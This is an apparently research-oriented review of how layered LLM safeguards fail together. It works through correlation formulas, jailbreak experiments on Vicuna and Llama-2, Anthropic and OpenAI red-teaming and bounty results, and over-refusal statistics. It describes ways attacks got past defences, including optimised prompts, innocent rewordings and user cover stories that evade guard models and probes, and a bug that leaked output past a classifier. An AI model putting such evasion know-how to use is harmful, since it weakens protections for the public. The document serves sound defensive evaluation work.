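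Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a system prompt meant to encourage refusals, and their results give some idea of how such a prompt interacts with refusal training. On Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak refusal training, the prompt reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 7% to 3% and of requests with a fixed nonsense suffix from 32% to 13%. It did not help against prompts that a search had optimised for each request (74% succeeded without it, 75% with it). On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily, the same kind of search succeeded 14.7% of the time without the prompt and 5.3% with it.

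A possible reason is that a system prompt can only strengthen a tendency to refuse that the model already has from training. According to earlier research cited by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a model's safety behaviour depends mostly on the first few tokens of its reply. If so, refusal training and system prompts would both work mainly by making the reply open with a refusal, and an attack that changes the opening would defeat both. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two models, both from 2023.

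Because the two layers share a network, one improvement can also strengthen both. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to prioritise the system prompt in simple conflicts that a program could grade, such as whether the model reveals a secret number. They left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a program can't grade those objectively. Even so, with safety rules in the system prompt, the trained model was about as helpful as the original and gave unsafe answers 0.7% of the time, down from 6.6%.

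A layer that blocks almost every individual attempt can still fail against persistent attackers. Guo and colleagues hired 127 red-teamers to attack the models on the simple tasks and adjust their attempts as they went. Against the original model, a single attempt worked only 1.5% of the time, but the red-teamers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks, making an average of 33 attempts per task. Against the trained model, a single attempt worked only 0.4% of the time, but they succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, making an average of 52 attempts per task.

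### Refusal training and the classifier

A classifier is usually a separate network, so an input that confuses the chat model won't necessarily confuse the classifier. But the two may have been trained on the same policy or examples, or built from the same base model, and they often rely on the same account of what the user wants.

The chat model and the classifier depend on the same policy, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from the same specification. If the policy omits a new kind of harm, the chat model may answer a request for it and the classifier may let the answer through, even though both work as intended. Anthropic writes Claude's constitution separately from the rules for its classifiers, which reduces this risk, but the same company still decides what both documents should cover.

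Shared training examples have a similar effect. If a developer uses one collection of red-team attacks to teach the chat model to refuse and the classifier to block, neither will have been trained on forms of request that the collection lacks. This follows from the explanation of jailbreaks as gaps in refusal training, but nobody appears to have measured how much separate collections would help.

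Developers often make a classifier by further training a general language model, as Meta did when it built Llama Guard from its Llama models. Sometimes that model is from the same family as the chat model. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks carry over better between similar models, so a jailbreak that works on the chat model might also be more likely to get past such a classifier. However, they tested only chat models, and a classifier has a different task.

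*IF-RewardBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested whether models acting as judges can tell which of two answers follows instructions better. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the judges often chose the answer that obeyed the user. On one group of examples with frequent conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A judge with this bias would approve the mistakes it should catch. However, these judges rate how well answers follow instructions, and a classifier trained to recognise weapon recipes may not have the same bias.

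Guo and colleagues tested the extreme case of a shared base model by using their trained model to check its own answers. This monitor was given the conversation, the answer and a statement of which instructions take priority. Red-teamers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks with the monitor (about 19 of 268) and 11.7% without it (about 31 of 265). A second copy of the same model may therefore still stop some attacks, perhaps because it sees the finished answer and only has to judge it, but the difference in success rates is small enough that chance could explain it. Guo and colleagues didn't try a monitor from another model family, so their results don't show how much using the same model weakened the protection.

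Self-checking has had mixed results elsewhere. When Mu and colleagues asked a model to correct its own answers, it followed the system prompt better on some tests but not on others. Guo and colleagues found that several add-on safeguards helped the original GPT-5-Mini on fixed tests, but some made the trained model less robust and less capable. A monitor controlled by a prompt may also share the system prompt's weakness, because it must follow its operator's instructions while reading text written by the attacker.

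The user's account of the request may be the most important shared cause of failure. If someone falsely claims to be a nurse, the chat model and the classifier receive the same claim, and neither can check it. Training them on different data or starting from different base models would not change that.

An experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed fits this explanation. In their main attack, a program recombined ready-made sentences around a harmful request. With a guard model in place, this succeeded 3% of the time. In a second attack, a language model rewrote the request itself in more innocent terms, and the success rate rose to 19%, even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. A prompt counted as a success only if it got past the guard and drew a harmful answer from the chat model, so the same innocent wording got past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test whether it worked on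 both for the same reason.

### Input and output classifiers

There is good reason to use both an input classifier and an output classifier, because they examine different texts. A user can disguise a question about explosives, but a useful answer still has to contain the information, so the output classifier may catch a request that the input classifier missed.

Input and output classifiers share a weakness in how harm is defined. If the definition covers making a weapon but not buying its parts, the input classifier will pass a request for a list of suppliers and the output classifier will pass the answer. In some stacks, one network does both jobs. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model, for instance, checks the prompt and then the response. If such a network classifies a topic poorly, both checks will be weak on that topic.

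Developers have to balance giving a classifier context against keeping it separate from the user's prompt. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the prompt along with the answer, which also exposes it to the user's cover story. Hong and colleagues found a similar problem in an automated grader, which judged the same answer differently depending on how the request was described to it. Anthropic's red-team results favour reading the prompt and answer together, so the added context may be worth the lost separation.

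### Activation probes and the model they read

An activation probe uses the model's internal activations, which the user can't write directly, so it should be harder to fool with a cover story than a text-only classifier. But those activations come from the model under attack, and a prompt that stops the model from treating a request as harmful may also remove the pattern the probe detects.

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B. It distinguished harmful from harmless ordinary prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts that the search had optimised against it. The highest score among those 300 was −10.5, well below the blocking threshold of −5.2.

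That search rejected any prompt that triggered the probe, so its success could reflect careful selection. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a further test that makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They took 100 prompts from a search that had ignored the probe and optimised only against the undefended model. These prompts succeeded 76% of the time without the probe and 75% with it, so the probe added almost no protection even against prompts that had not been selected to evade it.

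Either the attack changed the internal pattern that the probe reads, or the probe's training examples contained too few prompts of this kind. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. It also used a simple probe on an old model, so a production probe such as Anthropic's may perform better.

A probe may also have learned to detect something other than harm. A second probe, on an early layer of Vicuna-7B, separated two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.87) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64), so it had apparently learned to recognise topics or writing styles more than harm. A developer who tests a probe only on prompts like its training data could easily miss this.

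### What would separate the layers

The table lists a likely shared cause for each pair and a way to remove or reduce it. "Measured" means an experiment tested the shared cause itself. "Partly measured" means an experiment supports it without isolating it. "Argued" means the case for it is based on reasoning.

| Pair | Shared cause | What would separate them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and system prompt | One network carries out both, so one input can weaken both | Enforcing the operator's rule in software outside the model | Partly measured: *How Language Models Choose Sides*; Alotaibi and Ahmed |
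| Refusal training and classifier | The same policy wording and training examples | Separately written policies and separately collected attacks | Argued |
| Refusal training and classifier | Related base models | A classifier built on another developer's model | Partly measured, for judges and a self-monitor: *IF-RewardBench*; Guo and colleagues |
| Refusal training and classifier | The same user-written account of intent | Information the user can't write, such as a verified identity | Partly measured: Alotaibi and Ahmed |
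| System prompt and a monitor that follows a prompt | Both depend on a model obeying instructions while it reads hostile text | A classifier trained for one task, or a fixed rule | Argued |
| Input and output classifiers | The same definition of harm, sometimes the same network | Separate definitions and separate networks | Argued |
| Refusal training and activation probe | The attack may change the internal state that the probe reads | A classifier that reads the text with another network | Partly measured on one older model: Alotaibi and Ahmed |
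| Any two layers | Some requests are hard for every safeguard | Methods that find different requests hard | Coincident failures measured in programs: Knight and Leveson; argued for most safeguards |

No pair of safeguards can be labelled "measured" without qualification. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the shared network to explain why their safeguards failed together, but much of the overlap could come from some requests being easier to get answered than others. The choice of test requests and the automated grader may also have contributed. To isolate the network's effect, researchers would have to change the network while keeping the safeguards fixed.

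Separate development teams are probably not enough to make defences fail independently. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked apart, and their programs still failed together. A classifier from another developer uses a different network and different training examples, but both companies may have learned from much the same public text and published jailbreaks. Such a classifier should therefore help most against weaknesses specific to one developer.

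Defences can also use information from outside the prompt, such as an account's history, a verified employer or a record of earlier warnings. This information can contradict the story in a prompt, and the user can't change it by rewording the prompt. An attacker can still open a new account or borrow somebody else's, but this takes different skills from writing a jailbreak. Collecting this information also gives the developer more personal data to protect.

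Where possible, a rule enforced outside any model gives the clearest separation. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models obeyed a system prompt's ban on all tools barely more than half the time. An operator who doesn't connect the tools gets complete compliance, because no wording can make the model use a tool that isn't there. The same approach works for account permissions and request limits. But a fixed rule can't decide whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous, because it can't interpret the text.

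Using completely different technologies for two layers doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* considers a safety system with two channels, one containing software and the other only hardware, and allows for some demands being difficult for both. It shows that engineers can calculate a cautious upper limit on joint failures from the software's overall failure rate and how difficulty varies for the hardware, which they are more likely to know than how it varies for the software. A simple rule outside the model could offer a similar advantage in a chat service. If the developer knows exactly which requests the rule will miss, an auditor can test the other layers on those requests instead of assuming that those layers will catch them.

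## Calculating and measuring whether layers fail together

If two layers tend to miss the same attacks, the second helps less than one would expect from testing it alone. The shortfall depends on each layer's miss rate and on φ, the correlation between their failures.

### The formula for two layers

Suppose a tester sends the same prompts to two layers and notes which prompts each layer misses. The layers miss shares p1 and p2. The share that gets past both, which is the residual of the two-layer stack, is

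p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The first term, p1·p2, is the share of prompts that would get past both layers if their misses were independent. The second term corrects for correlation between the misses. To calculate φ, the tester makes a list for each layer, with 1 for every miss and 0 for every block, then takes the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two lists. φ is positive if the layers tend to miss the same prompts and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The square root is the product of the two lists' standard deviations. If either layer misses every prompt or none, the square root is zero and the first term alone gives the exact answer.

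Anyone who multiplies miss rates assumes that φ is 0, and even a small error in this assumption matters for layers that miss few attacks. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks together let through 1 in 10,000 if φ is 0, but about 11 in 10,000 if φ is 0.1. The result is the same for two cooling pumps that have a tenth of their failures in common. If each layer misses half of all attacks, a φ of 0.1 raises the share that gets through both only from 25% to 27.5%.

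φ can reach 1 only if both layers miss equally often. Otherwise, with p1 as the smaller miss rate, its highest possible value is

√(p1(1−p2) / (p2(1−p1)))

At the maximum φ, every attack that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker one adds nothing. When the layers have unequal miss rates, this maximum can be low enough to look harmless. For layers that miss 3% and 72% of attacks, it is 0.11.

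With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the residual. Suppose three layers each miss half of all prompts and φ is 0 for every pair. Multiplying the miss rates gives a residual of 12.5%, but the true share of prompts that all three miss could be anything from 0 to 25%.

### Three questions that need separate tests

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that nobody had measured the overlap between safeguards partly because researchers ran three different questions together.

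The first question is whether the same harmful requests can get past each layer. To answer it, a tester attacks each layer separately and compares the lists of requests that succeeded. The tester can word a request differently for each layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the request, whatever its wording, a behaviour.

The second question is whether both layers miss the same prompt. To test this, the tester has to send identical text to both. The formula is exact for this question because a real stack receives one prompt at a time.

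The third is what gets through when the layers are connected and an attacker works against the whole stack.

Suppose an attacker wants a phishing email. One wording gets past layer A and another gets past layer B, so both layers are vulnerable on this behaviour. But B may block the first wording, and A may block the second. The attacker would then need a third wording to get past the two layers together, and the separate results don't show whether one exists.

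Even a complete record of how each layer handles each prompt on its own can be misleading, because some safeguards change the prompt or add instructions to it. In an assembled stack, the next safeguard then receives different text than it did in its own test.

### Seven safeguards around an older model

To answer all three questions, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and then on Llama-2-7b-chat. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and 100 harmless counterparts. For each harmful request and safeguard, a program searched for a fluent prompt that would get past the safeguard and draw a harmful answer, typically trying 720 candidates. They ran each search three times with different random seeds, so each success rate for this attack is based on 300 attempts. A language model graded each answer five times, and they used the majority verdict.

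The table gives the results on Vicuna-7B. In the second attack, a language model read the chat model's replies and rewrote its own prompts. Over-refusal is the share of the 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | What it does | Success, main attack | Success, second attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
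| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual surface patterns | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the chat model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations nearer the input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
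| Guard model | Classifies both prompt and answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

An attack in this table counts as a success if it produces a harmful answer, so every rate includes the effect of Vicuna's own refusals. Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference against the main attack. The aggregator helped a little, and the guard model helped a lot.

### One pair worked through

The token-anomaly statistic and the perturbation aggregator have little in common. One applies a simple test to the text, and the other queries the chat model repeatedly. With miss rates of 0.74 and 0.65, they would let 0.48 of attacks through if they failed independently. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the two separately and compared which behaviours succeeded, φ was 0.525. The formula then gives

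0.74 × 0.65 + 0.525 × √(0.74 × 0.26 × 0.65 × 0.35) = 0.59

Counting the behaviours that succeeded against both safeguards also gives 59%. But when the researchers connected the safeguards and attacked them together, 66% of attempts succeeded. The aggregator alone let through 65%, so adding the other safeguard did not lower the success rate.

In the same-prompt test, the success rates on 800 prompts were 72.8% with the statistic and 57.0% with the aggregator. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results imply a φ of about 0.44 for the pair on these prompts, which gives a different joint success rate of about 51%. Most of the 800 prompts came from searches against other safeguards, whereas the assembled pair was tested on prompts made for it.

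Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 59% and 66% to interactions between safeguards. That is unlikely for this pair, because the statistic blocked almost nothing and so had little chance to interact with anything. The randomness of the search is a simpler explanation. When they attacked Vicuna repeatedly with no safeguard, each run succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, but partly on different ones, with an average φ of 0.620 between runs. The formula shows that two such runs would both succeed on only 67%. Combining separate runs in this way would therefore show a drop of 7 percentage points in attack success even with no safeguards in place. An attack on a connected pair is a single run, so chance failures count only once.

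### The correlation with no safeguard in place

That 0.620 is also the baseline for judging the other correlations. Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, behaviour-level φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and only five pairs exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and the confidence interval for a pair in one replicate was typically 0.34 wide. So no pair failed together measurably more often than two runs of the attack succeeded together with no safeguard present, even though the correlations on their own look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

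Runs can agree without any safeguard because some behaviours are easier to obtain than others. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for program inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the size of this effect in two ways. When they held constant how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the original average. They then fitted a statistical model in which behaviours differ in difficulty and safeguards otherwise fail independently. This model produced a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

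The safeguards' failures are still correlated, with φ near 0.6, so a stack of them lets more through than multiplying their failure rates predicts, whatever the cause of the correlation. But the results don't show that safeguards fail together because of how they work. The two probes are the most plausible case, since they read the same network and were trained on the same examples. They had the highest φ of any pair, both before adjustment for difficulty (0.646) and after it (0.268), but the experiment can't distinguish their overlap from the baseline.

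What a developer should change depends on why the layers fail together. If two mechanisms share a blind spot, replacing one of them should help. If both fail because the chat model readily answers certain requests, improving its refusal training on those requests may help more.

Pairs that include the guard model had a φ of only 0.014 to 0.110, but these low values don't show that the layers fail independently. The guard let through 3% of attacks and the likelihood filter 72%, and with rates that far apart, φ can't exceed about 0.11. The measured value for this pair was 0.110, so nearly every attack that got past the guard also got past the filter. Only nine of 300 attempts got past the guard, which is too few to establish how its failures relate to those of the other safeguards.

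The grader added some noise, but less than the search did. When the researchers split one replicate's repeated gradings into two sets, the two sets' verdicts on identical answers agreed with a φ of 0.926. One researcher labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly ones on which the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or returned no verdict. The researcher labelled 494 of them harmful and the automated graders 402, so the published success rates may be too low. Substituting the human labels lowered the baseline to 0.594, and no pair without the guard exceeded it.

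### When both layers receive the same prompt

To test whether the safeguards fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against unprotected Vicuna, and ran all 800 through every safeguard. One pair, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe, had a φ of exactly 1, as if they shared every weakness.

Neither safeguard blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both passed along whatever Vicuna wrote, so their results matched each other and the results with no safeguard. The anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. A φ of 1 between two safeguards can mean that neither blocked anything. A tester can check this by running the same prompts through the unprotected model and comparing each safeguard's results with that model's.

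The same check is needed before inferring that attacks transfer between defences. Leaving the guard aside, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were made for and 69.5% of the time against the others. This small gap doesn't show transfer, because four of the seven safeguards hardly changed what the attacker faced, so the search had nothing specific to adapt to.

These same-prompt results come from a single replicate, so unlike the behaviour-level results, they have no baseline from repeated runs for comparison.

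### What got through the assembled stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked six combinations of safeguards directly. The predicted column shows the share of behaviours that succeeded against every safeguard in the combination when each was tested separately.

| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured when assembled | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
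| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The prediction was too low for every stack. For the four pairs and the six-layer stack, the difference is larger than expected by chance, and the measured rate was higher than predicted in each of the three replicates. For the full stack, both rates are so close to zero that comparing them is not very informative.

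None of the four pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone, so each would have added the running time and false alarms of a second safeguard for no measurable gain in security. The six-layer stack did better than its best single layer by 7.4 percentage points. The improvement predicted from testing the layers separately was 17.4 points, so the stack achieved less than half of the expected benefit.

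Search randomness affects the six-layer prediction more than the predictions for pairs, because the six-layer prediction counts a behaviour as stopped if any one of six searches happened to fail on it. That probably explains part of the 10-point gap in the six-layer prediction. Interactions may explain some of the rest, since this stack includes two safeguards that change how the model generates its answer. The experiment can't show how much of the gap each cause explains. Either way, a developer who calculates a stack's residual from separate attacks on its layers will probably get an answer that is too optimistic.

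### Overlap and over-refusal

For harmless requests the arithmetic runs the other way. A harmful request has to get past every layer, but a harmless one fails if any layer stops it. If the layers refuse fractions f1, f2 and so on, and do so independently, the stack refuses

1 − (1−f1)(1−f2)(1−f3)…

With the seven over-refusal rates in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, this gives 81%. The share of harmless requests refused by at least one safeguard was only 60%, because the safeguards overlapped in what they refused. Complete overlap would have lowered the share to 39%, the rate of the refusal-priming prompt alone. A layer that fails on different inputs from the rest is useful against attacks, but it can also refuse harmless requests from ordinary users that the other layers would have allowed.

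The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused in its own test. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these extra refusals to the two safeguards that alter the model's input. The refusal-priming prompt makes the model more cautious, the aggregator gives it damaged copies of the question, and the probes then read activations changed by both the prompt and the aggregator. The evidence that the safeguards interact is stronger for harmless requests than for attacks, because the researchers did not search for prompts for the harmless requests and the gap was identical in all three replicates.

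The stack refused 398 of 400 requests from OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal. On its own, Vicuna had refused 16% of these requests, and the guard model 35%.

The full stack is hard to justify over the guard model alone. It lowered attack success from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, but raised over-refusal on the matched requests from 26% to 83%.

Calibration caused part of the problem. The researchers set the thresholds of the simpler filters and probes to block 1% of a general collection of instructions. At those thresholds, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests, which resemble its harmful ones much more closely than the general instructions do. A developer who measures false alarms on everyday traffic may therefore not notice how often a filter blocks harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those from chemists, nurses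 and security engineers.

### A second attack changes the ranking

Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attack, which used innocent rewordings, raised the guard model's miss rate to 19%. Before that attack, the guard model had looked like the only safeguard worth keeping. The three replicates gave miss rates of 22%, 17% and 19%, so the rise wasn't due to a single unusual run.

Both attacks succeeded against the guard in 3 of the 300 attempts, only the main attack in 6, and only the second in 55. An attacker who tried both would have succeeded in 64 cases, or 21%.

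All the other safeguards had lower miss rates under the second attack, as expected, since it typically tried only 24 candidates for each behaviour, compared with 720 in the main attack. The refusal-priming prompt, which was useless against the main attack, cut the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. The likelihood filter's miss rate varied most with the attack. The filter blocked every prompt that ended in a fixed nonsense suffix but none of the 100 fluent prompts in the same comparison. A miss rate and any φ calculated from it are therefore close to meaningless without a description of the attack.

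The conclusion about correlation did hold under the second attack. The baseline for this attack was much lower, at 0.296, and φ among the pairs without the guard ranged from 0.033 to 0.326. Only one pair exceeded the baseline, by 0.030. Difficulty explained 48% of the average correlation, compared with 71% under the first attack, so a developer could not apply either percentage to another system.

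### The same stack on Llama-2

On Llama-2-7b-chat with no safeguard, the main attack succeeded on only about 15% of attempts, which left too few successes for stable correlations. The first two replicates gave a single baseline comparison of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third replicate added two more baseline comparisons, 0.237 and 0.171, and the apparently clear result disappeared. A tester therefore needs more than one repeat to establish a baseline.

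The assembled stack again did worse than predicted. Without the guard model, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests and the 5.3% that its strongest layer let through alone. With the guard, none of the 300 attempts succeeded, but the full stack refused every harmless request in both test sets. Llama-2 alone refused 50% of the matched requests and 88% of those from OR-Bench.

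Two results on Llama-2 show that block rates can mislead. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so almost the same attacks succeeded with the probe as without it (φ = 0.965). The anomaly statistic blocked fewer prompts, 295, but stopped many more that would have worked.

The perturbation aggregator may even have made Llama-2 less safe. On prompts from the search against the aggregator, attacks succeeded 53% of the time with it and 42% without it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and there was almost none on prompts written for the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that small changes to a prompt can disrupt the model's refusal as well as the attack. If most of the altered copies then get a harmful answer, the majority rule selects one of those answers.

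### What the revised study corrected

The figures above come from a revision of November 2026. In the first version, published in August, searches against different safeguards mistakenly shared the same sequence of random numbers. If neither of two safeguards blocked anything or changed the search's target, the program repeated the same search, and the two sets of results differed only through grading noise. The resulting φ could look like evidence of a shared weakness when it was an artifact of the test program. In the revision, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every search its own seed and checked that the finished prompts rarely coincided.

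They also changed how they handle missing grades. The August version counted an answer as harmless if the grader returned no usable score. The revision sends such answers to a second grader, which rated 167 of 240 harmful. Counting them all as harmless would have lowered the main attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

The researchers also stopped setting the thresholds on the same harmless requests they used to measure over-refusal, as they had in the August version. That reuse had made the token-anomaly statistic in particular look more effective than it was. It let through 35% of attacks with the old thresholds and 64% with thresholds set on separate data.

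In August, separate tests predicted that 19% of attacks would get past the six-layer stack, but a direct attack on the stack found no prompt that did. The researchers concluded that such predictions were too pessimistic, but the revised result shows that they were too optimistic. The revised search starts from prompts that already work on the model without safeguards, and it keeps developing candidates after a safeguard blocks them. Better searching probably explains much of the reversal, though the thresholds also changed.

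### Correlations in other kinds of stack

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a sharper difference between mechanisms in a study of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Yang tested how well a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges stopped harmful actions, such as deleting a production database. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. Two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, nearly five times the predicted 1.1%.

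Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges are equivalent to 1.3 layers, while the rules and the judge are equivalent to 2.1. Typical φ values were 0.342 between judges and 0.002 between the rules and a judge.

Even a φ this close to zero didn't establish that the layers were independent. No pair of rules and judge met Yang's statistical standard for independence, mostly because there was too little data. The actions also came from fixed collections, with no attacker adapting to the defence. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. On a collection of cloud-computing tasks that the rules weren't designed for, they missed 52.9% even though nobody was trying to evade them.

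One of Yang's experiments shows why a layer's own score is a poor guide to its value in a stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth. But any panel of three judges already caught everything the extra rules newly caught, so the rules didn't improve a stack that included such a panel.

Separating difficulty from mechanism was no easier here than in the jailbreak study. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' joint failures, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and whether passing an action to a human counted as a miss. Yang also compared the judges' correlations with a range of 0.30 to 0.75 for jailbreak defences, but those figures match the uncorrected August version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper.

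Moderate correlations add up quickly as the number of models grows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models had an average φ of 0.391. A standard formula for k equally correlated voters gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

k / (1 + (k−1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. This formula is for judges whose votes count equally, so it can't be applied directly to layered defences, where a block by any one layer is enough to stop a prompt.

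Cunningham and colleagues found that, in Anthropic's commercial system, an activation probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than the scores of two external classifiers did with each other. This suggests that the probe uses different information, but it is only partial evidence that the layers fail separately. Two layers' scores can correlate weakly across all exchanges even if both layers miss the same few attacks, and those are the attacks that get through.

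### Why the numbers don't carry over to current services

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat date from 2023 and are much smaller than today's flagship models. Vicuna gives harmful answers so readily that the main attack had almost nothing left to optimise. Newer models have had much more refusal training, and commercial classifiers are trained on far more attacks than the simple probes in this study were. The φ for a current stack could therefore be higher or lower than the value Alotaibi and Ahmed measured. Their tests also used single messages, so they don't show whether two layers would fail together over a long conversation.

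Repeating the study on a well-defended service would be difficult because φ can be measured only when both layers sometimes fail. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and φ is 0.1, a tester would need about 9,000 attempts to expect ten joint misses. If φ were 0, the tester would need 100,000, and the developer might well change one of the layers before the test ended.

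## Testing the whole service against an attacker who adapts

When joint failures are too rare to measure φ, an evaluator can attack the whole service and count what gets through. The result depends on the choice of target, requests, attacker and grader. Anthropic's classifiers are a useful example because the company has published tests of two generations of them and described several problems it had while testing.

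*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation, which paired an input classifier with an output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues described the second, which added the exchange classifier and the activation probe.

### Fix the version and interface

The evaluator has to decide whether to test the deployed service or a laboratory copy. A copy is easier to log and take apart, but it may behave differently from what customers use.

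In Anthropic's first bug bounty, which paid outsiders to attack a prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that such bugs can work as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the system end to end. An evaluator can spot this kind of fault by checking whether any harmful text that reached the user was flagged in the logs.

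Test results depend on the level of access as much as on the model. With standard access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks in creating proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a security flaw is real. With access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, it completed 92%. Two evaluators who get very different results from the same model should first check whether their accounts have the same level of access.

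The service should also stay the same throughout the test. If a developer patches it halfway through, the overall success rate doesn't accurately describe either version. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during a public demonstration in February 2025, although it says it could respond to new attacks on a real service.

### Choose harmful and harmless requests

The harmful requests should be ones that a malicious person would need answered. Participants in the first bounty tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The hardest question was answered in only 4 reports and the easiest in more than 30. A different set of questions could therefore have made the same service look much stronger or weaker. If dropping one or two questions changes the conclusion, the set is too small or too uneven.

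The harmless requests should include both ordinary traffic and legitimate questions close to the forbidden topic. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. This increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a test that used only everyday traffic could miss refusals that affect chemists.

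The service should be tested on requests that were not used to tune it. When Cunningham and colleagues combined their probe with a classifier, they chose the weighting that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set itself. This probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is, though equal weights did almost as well. A clear drop in performance on new requests would suggest that the tuning fitted the old ones too closely.

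### Set the attacker's knowledge and budget

The simulated attacker should know at least as much as a determined outsider could find out. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, participants could also submit a second time after learning which of their first answers had passed. OpenAI gives its red-teamers still more information, including the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. The extra information makes the test harder to pass, so a good result is more convincing. But an ordinary user may not be able to find a jailbreak that was discovered with such access.

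The budget includes the number of people, their time, the rewards and the computing power. The first bounty had 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000, but nobody found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions. For automated attacks, computing power is the main limit. One part of OpenAI's testing of Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack.

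The public demonstration shows how easily a test can be too short. Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude whose classifiers guarded against questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have reported no complete success. Anthropic introduced cash prizes on the third day, which may have encouraged people to keep going. When most successes come late in a test, a longer test would probably find more.

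This universal jailbreak came from the demonstration, though Anthropic later described it loosely as the result of a bug bounty. The earlier bounty on the prototype produced no universal jailbreak.

### Run single-turn, multi-turn and model-specific attacks

Fixed single-turn prompts are easy to rerun, so they are useful for comparing versions of a service. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts for its automated test. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. They discarded prompts that failed against a helpful-only model, which is trained to assist but not to refuse. Without this check, an evaluator may credit the safeguards with stopping prompts that wouldn't have worked on any model.

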